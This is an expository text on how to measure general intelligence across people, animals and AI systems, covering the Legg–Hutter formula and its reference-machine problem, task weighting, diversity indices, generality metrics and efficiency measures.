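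The remaining choice, which Chollet favours, is to match both sides on the same basic knowledge. The tester publishes a list of this knowledge, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and chooses tasks that need nothing else. Neither side is penalised for knowing what is on the list, whether that knowledge came from genes, programming or training. For example, a hypothetical machine might need 5,000 actions to finish the simpler game of Dubey and colleagues, with or without familiar pictures. People beat it in the ordinary version, where they need 3,000 actions. But the meaning of ladders and princesses isn't on the list, so a matched test would use the redrawn version, in which people need 6,500 actions and the machine wins.

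Matching prior knowledge is the most sensible choice for comparing how people and machines learn, though the match is never exact. A machine may lack some of the knowledge on the list, which warm-up tasks can reveal. People know things that aren't on the list and can't forget them for the test. For example, the people who supplied the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had presumably played other video games. A tester can estimate how much this extra knowledge helps by giving some volunteers a version with the familiar cues and others a version without them, then reporting how long each group took.

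## Choosing and weighting the goals and environments

Even if two agents start a test with the same knowledge, their ranking depends on which tasks the tester chooses and how much each one counts. A general test covers many environments, so someone has to decide how to combine the results. Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt to do this without relying on personal preference.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

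They define an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ (capital upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the description length of μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a description length of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

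The reward defines the goal, so the formula has no separate symbol for it. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so whatever triggers the reward becomes its goal. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense is therefore a whole task, including its goal. For example, a chess program that rewards winning and one that rewards losing are two different environments.

The timing of the reward also determines how much learning speed matters. In one of their examples, an agent can move up or down, and in round k it receives 2^(−k) if its move differs from the previous one. The best policy is to alternate. Less than a thousandth of the total reward is left after ten rounds, so an agent that takes that long to notice the pattern gains almost nothing from it. Other environments spread their rewards over a longer time.

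The weights have to shrink because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments smaller weights to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. If simple environments weigh most, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that this is one particular type of Bayesian thinking, in which an agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates it as evidence comes in.

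Hibbard (2008) objects in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the programs here are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so they should arguably count for more. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that a complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. They are right, but the weighting is still unbalanced. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a description length above 100 bits, yet the rest determine almost the whole score. Hibbard accepts that any infinite sum must give very complex environments hardly any weight.

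### A different computer, a different winner

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B. The table shows the reward each agent collects and the description lengths of the environments on two reference machines.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Reward of B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| First machine: length and weight | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 5 bits, 1/32 | A 0.25, B 0.27 |
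| Second machine: length and weight | 1 bit, 1/2 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 5 bits, 1/32 | A 0.47, B 0.33 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.25, and B scores about 0.27. On the second, A scores much higher than B. The agents are the same in both cases, and each description length differs by at most one bit between the machines.

Switching computers can change description lengths only up to a fixed limit, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of computer can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the computer is simple.

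Hibbard shows that a poorly chosen reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, we can build a reference machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with ten zeros. That environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 1/1,000. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a remainder too small to matter in most comparisons.

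*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that changing the weights can move an agent from the highest possible score to nearly the lowest. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI always picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Legg and Hutter's weights, so it gets the highest possible score if the tester uses the same weights. But a tester can put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever, and spread the rest over all the other environments, as the theory requires. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

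Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the top as the tester likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Bad starting assumptions can do more lasting harm to an agent than to a predictor. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence gets the right answer after every guess, so bad assumptions lead to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. If it starts out convinced that any departure from its usual actions will end in disaster, it may never try anything else, and so never learn that it was wrong.

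Those starting assumptions are built-in knowledge, and they help an agent only to the extent that they match the tester's weights. An agent may therefore score high because its makers guessed the weights correctly. It may even score high by repeating memorized actions, since Leike and Hutter prove that a table of AIXI's actions for a finite number of initial steps can score almost as well as AIXI itself.

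Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural choice of universal machine by letting the machines simulate one another and looking for a stable set of probabilities for them, but no stable set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate into some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, somebody still has to choose the standard machine. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) considers agents that are part of an environment able to run any program, and uses that environment as the reference machine. This is sensible for agents that share a world, but it doesn't help to compare agents from different worlds.

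The worst cases are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Their theorems prove that a stable ranking isn't guaranteed, but whether switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how real agents rank has to be tested.

### Why equal weights don't help

Giving all environments equal weight makes the test useless, though it is possible if their number is finite and might appeal to a tester who distrusts every other set of weights. This result is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem.

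In a game with two buttons and two rounds, an environment is a table that fixes whether each button gives one point or nothing in each round. The table has four entries, so there are 16 possible tables. If an agent presses the left button in the first round and gets a point, eight tables remain possible. In the second round, each button gives a point in four of those eight, so the first result doesn't help the agent choose its next press. Averaged over all 16 tables, every agent gets one point per game, whether it reasons well or presses buttons at random.

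Now suppose each button gives the same number of points in both rounds, which leaves four tables. An agent that presses left, and switches to right only if left gave no points, averages 1.25 points, while one that always presses left still averages 1. Learning helps because the tester has excluded the environments in which past rewards don't predict future ones.

Hibbard proved the general result for environments that have a limited number of states and never return to the same state, with equal weight given to all environments of the same size. He argues that the physical universe also never returns to the same state, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. People can still learn because similar situations tend to turn out similarly, a pattern that equal weights don't reflect.

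A useful test has to favour environments with some regularity, so Pfister and Jud can't mean every possible environment equally when they ask for "diverse environments". Choosing which regularities to include is already a choice of weights.

### Weights from the world the agent lives in

If some choice is unavoidable, one option is to base it on the tasks the agent will actually face. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defined "pragmatic general intelligence" this way. He wanted a measure that suits people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* gives the formula:

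Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), where the sum is over environments μ, goals g and time periods T.

The weight ν(μ) is the probability of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal within it. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible period over which to judge that goal and 0 if it isn't, so that nobody marks a gardener on ten minutes' growth. V is the reward that the agent can expect for pursuing the goal over that period. (Goertzel also defined a measure of breadth.)

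For example, a household robot might have 90 per cent of its jobs in the kitchen and 10 per cent in the garden. In the kitchen, 80 per cent of the jobs are washing-up and 20 per cent are cooking, while all the garden jobs are watering. One robot scores 0.9 at washing-up, 0.1 at cooking and 0.2 at watering. Its total is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.69. Another robot scores 0.5 at everything, so its total is 0.5. In a restaurant where 90 per cent of the jobs are cooking and the rest are washing-up, the first robot's total falls to 0.18 and the second's stays at 0.5.

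The main advantage of this approach is that each ranking is correct for the place it describes. A tester can check the weights by watching what the robots do. Goertzel describes a method for estimating the whole measure from observations of a real system in a real environment. Separating goals from environments also lets a tester change one and keep the other.

If environments are weighted by how often an agent encounters them, there is no longer a single scale for all agents. In a world that contained only chess, Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents. Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance, since a kitchen fire is rare but a robot's response to it matters a great deal. A tester can give the fire extra weight, but then has to judge how much.

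Weights taken from the real world also favour agents that evolution or their makers have fitted to that world. Goertzel and Monroe remark in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017) that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in 17. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel outlined a suggestion for humanlike weights that starts from the need to communicate with others in shared physical surroundings. Such weights are reasonable for a test of humanlike intelligence, but in a comparison between people and machines they give people credit for much of the built-in knowledge that a knowledge-relative measure is supposed to discount.

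Goertzel and Monroe concede that this kind of measure always depends on who defines complexity. They add that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language to describe the world. If so, a tester who fixes that language beforehand does not measure that part of intelligence.

### Sampling programs instead of adding them up

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimate it by sampling environments. They generate each environment's program by choosing bits at random until the program is complete. A program of length l turns up with probability 2^(−l), so shorter programs are already sampled more often, in proportion to their weight. The tester runs the agent in each sampled environment and takes the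 plain average of its rewards, because weighting them again would count simplicity twice.

This differs slightly from the original formula, because every program that produces an environment contributes to its weight, not only the shortest. But it saves a lot of computation by not calculating complexities. The C-test, an older test by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, did calculate them. According to Legg and Veness, it had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

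The reference machine is based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each program takes the agent's action as input and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round is discarded. One extra bit determines whether the sign of every reward is flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

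Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks which action has earned the highest average reward, then three increasingly refined versions of a standard method for learning from rewards. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials it did worse relative to the others because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, so the length of a trial affects the ranking much as the weights do.

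The order barely changed when Legg and Veness gave the machine more or fewer symbols, or swapped the reward and the observation. But these are small changes to one machine. A machine built around lists would favour environments that involve lists, and one built around logical rules would favour logic puzzles. Legg and Veness acknowledge that BF gives them only one data point, though they take some comfort that it was the first machine they tried.

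The kind of environment can make a large difference to test results. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple learning program in small artificial worlds with random connections between places, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness, who cite this result, suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) returns to the C-test, with a language model as the reference machine. The test-taker sees the start of a series and has to give the next five terms. One series begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. On a bare machine like BF, a program would have to spell out the names to continue this list. A language model needs only a hint such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty is the size in bits of the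 smallest hint that the composing program finds, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model then uses to reach the answer. The more predictable a hint's words are to the model, the fewer bits the hint takes.

This gives up the attempt to be neutral between cultures and species. The test is designed so that common human knowledge adds little complexity, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture. The test also consists only of series, so it can't measure how well an agent explores, a limitation Legg and Veness had already criticized in the original C-test.

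Hernández-Orallo made a rare check on whether the ranking survives a change of reference machine, running the procedure with three small language models in that role and testing the same 12 models each time. The broad order held, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed places. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude's success rate fell to a third at 105 bits and Gemini's at 94. With Phi-4-reasoning, this happened at 97 bits for Claude and 125 for Gemini. Different items also qualified under each machine, 51 in one case and 38 in the other, so the items themselves may explain some of the change. Either way, a gap of that size between two models in the middle of a ranking doesn't mean much.

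### Choosing and publishing weights

A tester should first write down which tasks the result is meant to cover. To choose a robot for a particular household, a month's record of that household's chores is a better source of weights than any theory. For a claim about general ability, sampled programs are more suitable because nobody picks the individual tasks. Hibbard recommends writing them in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, which makes them more like the physical world. He also sets a minimum and a maximum program length so that a few tiny programs can't dominate the score. In Legg and Veness's test, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up nearly 40 per cent of the environments.

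The tester should publish the weights before anyone runs the test. Someone who had already seen the results of A and B could make either one win by changing a single description length by one bit. For sampled tasks, publishing the weights means publishing the language, the length and time limits, and the program that draws the tasks. The tester should keep the tasks secret until the test is over and give every agent the same practice set beforehand. All agents should then face the same sample, as in Legg and Veness's test, so that none of them wins by drawing easier tasks.

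Afterwards, the tester should publish every agent's result on every task, so that readers can apply their own weights. If one agent does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it scores higher overall whenever every task has a positive weight. This can happen only in a limited test. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments, because for every agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else.

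If each agent is better in some environments, the tester can calculate the weights at which the ranking changes. A beats B by 0.4 in the first environment, and B beats A by 0.7 and 0.8 in the other two. A therefore wins whenever the first environment carries more than two-thirds of the total weight, and B wins whenever it carries less than about 64 per cent. Under the first reference machine, its weight was 62 per cent, and under the second it was 84 per cent. Readers can then judge whether any plausible use of the agents would give one kind of task so large a share.

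With hundreds of tasks, it is easier to generate many sets of weights at random, for example by doubling some weights and halving others, and count how often each agent has the highest score. The tester can reasonably rank B first under weights of that kind if it has the highest score in 95 per cent of the sets, but should report that the order depends on the weights if the figure is 55 per cent.

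## Measuring how diverse the tasks and the successes are

Published weights show how much each task counts, but not how varied the tasks are. A test of 100 tasks may contain 100 kinds of problem or 100 versions of one kind. An agent that solves half the tasks in a varied test may have solved some of every kind, or all of a few kinds and none of the rest. A tester therefore needs separate measures of how diverse the tasks are and how evenly an agent succeeds across them.

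### Counting kinds of task

Suppose a test has ten tasks: eight versions of one maze, an arithmetic problem and a word puzzle. It contains three kinds of task, but it is less diverse than a test with equal numbers of each. Ecologists have the same problem when most of the trees in a forest are oaks. They calculate an effective number of species, which is how many equally common species would be just as diverse.

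One way to do this is the inverse Simpson index. If we draw a task at random, put it back and draw again, the chance of getting the same kind twice is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. With N equally common kinds, the chance would be 1/N. The effective number of kinds is therefore 1/0.66, or about 1.5.

The other common way uses entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the kind of a randomly drawn task. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each kind's share of the tasks. Here H is about 0.64. With N equally common kinds, H would be ln N, so the effective number is e^0.64, or about 1.9. Entropy gives more weight to rare kinds than the Simpson index does, so the arithmetic problem and the word puzzle raise the effective number more here than they do under Simpson.

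The choice of index usually matters less than how the tester sorts the tasks into kinds. If four of the eight mazes have moving walls and the tester counts those as a separate kind, the entropy-based number rises from 1.9 to 3.3, even though the tasks are the same.

### From kinds to degrees of similarity

Sorting forces a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, avoids this by using a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of tasks. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out, the tester writes the similarities of n tasks in an n-by-n table K, with 1 for each task compared with itself, and divides every entry by n. The score is then

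VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the divided table. Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares of the kinds in the entropy formula. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

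With two tasks of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the two tasks count as 1.75.

Suppose that, among the ten tasks, the arithmetic problem and the word puzzle have no similarity to any other task. If any two mazes have a similarity of 1, the score is 1.9, as before. The score rises to 3.6 if their similarity is 0.8, and to 6.5 if it is 0.5. The choice of similarity function can therefore more than triple the score.

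The similarities usually come from an embedding model, which turns each text or image into a long list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the score's absolute value depends on the embedding model and the similarity function. A tester can compare the scores of two tests that used the same model, but a score such as "32 effective tasks" means little without the model's name.

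The score is still useful for showing when a test is padded with similar items. *Video-Index* (2026) applied it to tests of video understanding, treating two items as similar only if both their videos and their questions were alike. A draw of 200 items contained a median of 32 effective items, and 39 of the tests had 20 or fewer. In 63 tests, near-duplicate questions made up at least half of the items.

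*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) shows how widely the results of reasonable methods can differ. It counts the distinct designs among 73 websites. A version of the Vendi score that corresponds to the inverse Simpson index gives 12.0 when it compares whole pages and 16.3 when it compares only a shallow crop of each page. Sorting the sites into six types, with each leftover site as its own type, gives 6.0 by the inverse Simpson index and 8.0 by entropy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole-page Vendi score runs from 9.1 to 15.0, so a small difference between two collections of this size wouldn't mean much.

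Bad tasks can also inflate the score, because a garbled question is unlike any other. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) deals with this by counting distinct tasks only among the useful ones. Experts also grouped the tasks by meaning to check the automatic score. An intelligence test needs the same precaution, especially if a program generates the tasks.

More seriously, an embedding of a task's text reflects the task's wording and subject more than what it takes to solve the task. A subtraction problem about apples and one about planets may look far apart even though the same method solves both. Human judges can make this mistake too. The two versions of Dubey and colleagues' simpler game, with and without familiar pictures, were different tasks for people but practically the same task for the learning program.

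### Comparing what it takes to solve them

In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) measure the distance between two tasks by training neural networks on mixtures of them, from all of one to all of the other. If a network's score on each mixture is the weighted average of its scores on the separate tasks, the results lie on a straight line and the distance is zero. If learning the tasks together helps or hurts, the results form a curve, and the distance is the area between the curve and the line. They use these distances to place each task at a point in a space, producing a kind of learned task embedding based on how networks perform rather than how the tasks are worded.

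By this measure, the distance from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, is 0.018. Pereyda and Holder consider the two closely related because the same method generally solves both, although most people would have called them quite different. The distance from MNIST to itself was 0.00017 rather than zero because training involves some chance.

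Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that the distance depends on which networks the tester trains. This makes a small distance hard to interpret, because a large enough network could learn two unrelated tasks at once without performing worse on either, and the measure would then place the tasks close together.

*ARC-AGI-3* instead compared games by program length. It counted two games as too alike if a joint solution was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions are 400 lines each, for example, the games are too alike when the joint program has 400 lines or fewer. This measure has the advantage of ignoring how the games look, and it doesn't require a pool of trained networks. However, it depends on the programming language and on how well someone writes the solutions.

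The threshold is very lenient. Suppose the two 400-line solutions share 350 lines. A joint program needs those 350 plus 50 for each game, or 450 in total, which is only 44 per cent shorter than 800. The games therefore count as different, although seven-eighths of each solution is the same. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, no joint program can be more than 50 per cent shorter, because a program that solves both games also solves each one. The test would then detect only pairs that one program solves without any additions. Real solutions are rarely as short as possible, so the test can detect somewhat more in practice, but a threshold of 20 or 30 per cent would be better at detecting partial overlap.

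The distance between the test tasks and an agent's training tasks also matters when measuring intelligence relative to knowledge. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) control this distance by choosing which rules to leave out of training. Their worlds are Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid, where every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. For example, a rule might require each number in column 6 to be three more than the number in the same row of column 1, starting again at 1 after 6.

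They trained small neural networks on 500 worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each. One version of the network received a short symbolic description of the extra rules, another received two solved puzzles from the same world, and a third received no information about the rules. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles in which the network filled in every cell correctly.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two examples |
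|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of familiar rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of familiar rules that never occurred together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule linking two columns, after training on other column links | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| The same kind of rule, after training on no column links | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

New combinations of familiar rules were hardly a challenge, so a tester who counted each combination as a new kind of task would greatly overstate the test's diversity. Greater novelty also did not always make a task harder. Networks with two examples did better on an entirely new rule (90.8 per cent) than on a new pairing of old ones (82.3), as long as they had trained on similar rules. This comparison is rough because the rows use different test worlds and some different training sets. But the last two rows use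 the same test worlds, and there the networks scored 26 points lower with examples and 44 points lower with descriptions when the other column links were removed.

In the last row, the network scored lower with a correct description than with no information. Gangloff and Hůla think it relied on descriptions and never learned to work out rules from the grid. Their evidence is that hiding the description in half of the training examples raised the score from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent.

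These results all come from one type of network with little more than a million parameters, so large language models may behave differently. The method also requires control over training. With a commercial model, the tester doesn't know which rules appeared together in the training data, and can only guess how new a task is to the model.

### How evenly an agent succeeds

Goertzel proposed a "degree of generality" in 2010 to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. The version in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, which he calls intellectual breadth, is the entropy of an agent's successes across contexts, where a context is an environment, a goal and a period of time. The tester multiplies each context's weight by the agent's achievement there per unit of computing effort, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. This gives shares p that add up to 1, and the breadth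 is −Σ p ln p.

Suppose both robots use the same computing effort in the household where 72 per cent of the jobs are washing-up. The robot that is good only at washing-up has a breadth of 1.3 effective jobs, and the even robot, which scores 0.5 at everything, has a breadth of 2.2. The even robot's breadth is less than 3 because most of the household's jobs are washing-up.

If the even robot then learns to wash up perfectly and stays at 0.5 on the other jobs, its breadth falls from 2.2 to 1.7, even though it hasn't got worse at any job. Breadth here measures evenness, which Goertzel treats as largely separate from how well an agent performs, so a drop in breadth doesn't by itself show a loss of ability.

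Breadth also doesn't account for difficulty. Any agent with limited ability will do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so its performance will look uneven on a test with a wide range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore define an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is.

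They start from ψ(h), the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h, and calculate:

- capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the success curve;
- the moment, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks;
- spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²);
- generality, Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it, M equals Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The spread increases when an agent solves harder tasks but fails some easier ones.

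The table applies this to five invented agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 4. The last column gives Goertzel's breadth as an effective number, with the four difficulty bands as equally weighted contexts.

| Agent solves | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Capability | Spread | Generality | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easier half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | infinite | 2.0 |
| Fewer as difficulty rises | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
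| Half at every level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Only the harder half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Only the easiest quarter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1.0 |

For the second agent, M is 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.5, so the spread is √(5 − 4) = 1.

With equal numbers of tasks in each band, the first four agents would all average 50 per cent. Breadth favours the agent that solves half the tasks at every level, while generality favours the one that solves the easier half. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have a good reason for ranking by generality, because an agent that misses tasks at every level may be neglecting a whole subject. In their example, one agent fails every problem in one of four areas, easy or hard. An agent with high generality is also more predictable, because its success on a task depends mostly on the task's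 difficulty.

Generality has to be reported alongside capability because it doesn't measure how much an agent can do. An agent that solves only the easiest quarter of the tasks is as general as one that solves the easier half. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced an earlier form of the metric, noted that two systems can have the same generality and behave very differently. In its extreme example, one agent always succeeds and another always fails, and both are infinitely general because they are perfectly consistent.

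### People, animals and machines

To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality so that 1 means an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, 0 means that success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 means that an agent solves only the hardest tasks. They gave 496 people a set of mazes, and the average generality was 0.31. About 13 per cent scored below zero, so they did worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suited only certain mazes.

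In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series based on such progressions but missed simple ones based on other patterns, which an average score would not have shown.

Ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Their generality averaged only 0.28, because their performance declined slightly over the whole range, with no sudden collapse. This pattern doesn't fit the way researchers often summarise the task, by the number of correct answers before the first mistake, which treats memory as working perfectly up to a limit and then failing.

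In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were the most general group. People and macaques always got more than 60 per cent of the least distorted pictures right, which none of the six neural networks managed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in their results for a set of simple environments where the player learns from rewards, basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

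They also looked for a trade-off between capability and generality. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea of a general factor in intelligence, had suggested that this factor is stronger in less able groups. If the same held for generality, more capable agents should be less general. Only one of 13 analyses showed this clearly, with a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality among 419 programs that identify species of iris flower. When they used another measure of how difficult each flower is to identify, the correlation was 0.11.

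That reversal shows how much the metric depends on the measure of difficulty. A measure taken from the task itself, such as the number of smells to remember, doesn't depend on who else took the test. A tester can also call tasks difficult if other agents fail them, but then an agent's generality partly reflects whether it fails at the same tasks as the others. Averages from the two approaches are not comparable. The 53 orangutans in the study averaged 0.74 and the people in the maze test averaged 0.31, but this doesn't show that orangutans are more general than people, because the orangutans' figure is based on a ranking of their own results.

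### Looking for what is missing

All these measures describe only the tasks in the test. A test could have 30 effective kinds of arithmetic and nothing that requires memory, and its Vendi score would not reveal the gap. Nor would the score reveal that all the tasks share one format. Pereyda and Holder criticise collections that contain only video games, and note that tests for language models use only questions and answers. A thousand written questions about exploring a building may differ greatly in wording without requiring an agent to explore one.

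To find such gaps, a tester needs a list of abilities drawn up independently of the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides one as a set of 18 demand scales. Each scale measures how much a task requires one ability or field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science, with zero for tasks that don't require it. A language model follows written instructions to rate every task on every scale. The tester can then count the tasks at each level of each scale.

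Suppose a test labelled "reasoning" has 500 questions, of which 450 rate 0 or 1 for logical reasoning and 4 for specialist knowledge. It is mainly a test of knowledge, and an agent could do well with very little reasoning. The scales also fit the generality metric, because a tester can plot an agent's success against the level of demand on each scale separately. But they can't reveal an ability that nobody put on the list, and the accuracy of the ratings depends on the model that makes them.

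Even when a test covers every ability, an average score can hide one that the agent lacks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes this criticism of the test by Hendrycks and his co-authors, which gives equal weight to ten abilities drawn from psychology. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on storing new memories would score 90 out of 100, although it couldn't build on anything it experienced.

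Reynolds suggests giving more weight to abilities that other abilities depend on, but his illustrative weights don't solve this problem. They give memory storage only 7 per cent, so the same system would score 93. His proposal to teach a system something and test it again after a delay is more useful, because it shows directly whether the system has retained anything. A tester can also publish the lowest ability score next to the average. But if each ability has only a few tasks, the lowest score may be bad luck, so the tester should repeat that part of the test with new tasks before calling it a gap.

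## Measuring efficiency: per unit of what?

Two agents can succeed equally well at the same tasks while one uses far more resources. A tester who counts only one resource can miss the difference, because an agent can often use less of one resource by using more of another. For example, a tester who counts only moves would rate a chess player as efficient for playing one perfect move, even if the player wasted an hour finding it.

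### What each resource hides

Counting examples suits a test of learning, because an agent that picks up a rule from three examples has drawn more from each than one that needs 3,000. But the count doesn't reflect how much processing the agent does, since it is the same whether the agent goes over each example once or 10,000 times. The count also leaves out examples of similar tasks that the agent saw before the test, so a tester who measures efficiency per example still has to estimate prior knowledge.

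In a game or a laboratory, where an agent learns by trying things, the number of actions it takes shows whether it chooses them well. ARC-AGI-3 scores agents on this number. An agent can keep it low by thinking longer before each move, or by building its own simulation of the game and making its mistakes there. Either approach may well be intelligent, but the action count can't distinguish it from seeing the right move at once.

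Counting computation would expose the simulation and any blind search, but it would miss work done before the test. For example, a program that looks up its answers in a table does almost no computing during the test. Nobody knows how to equate operations in a brain with operations in a chip, so this count mostly suits comparisons between machines.

Time can be measured for both, and in an emergency it may be all that matters. But it doesn't show how much hardware was used. Vahdati and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in its expensive run on ARC-AGI-1 and only six in its cheap run. With enough chips to make all the attempts at once, both runs would take about the same time.

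Energy use can be measured in both people and machines, but estimates of it can be very loose. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a brain running on 20 watts uses 2,400 joules in two minutes on a puzzle, and that AI systems need a million to ten million times as much. This can't be right for the cheapest systems in their own survey. A million times 2,400 joules is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $67 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.17 a puzzle. The figure for people leaves out the rest of the body, and neither figure includes the energy it took to raise the person or train the model.

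Money puts hardware, electricity and labour on one scale, and buyers care about it. But prices can change while the agent stays the same, and a company may sell access at a loss to win customers. Even past costs are uncertain. The survey puts o3's expensive run at about $4,500 a puzzle, while the estimate of $3,460 is almost a quarter lower.

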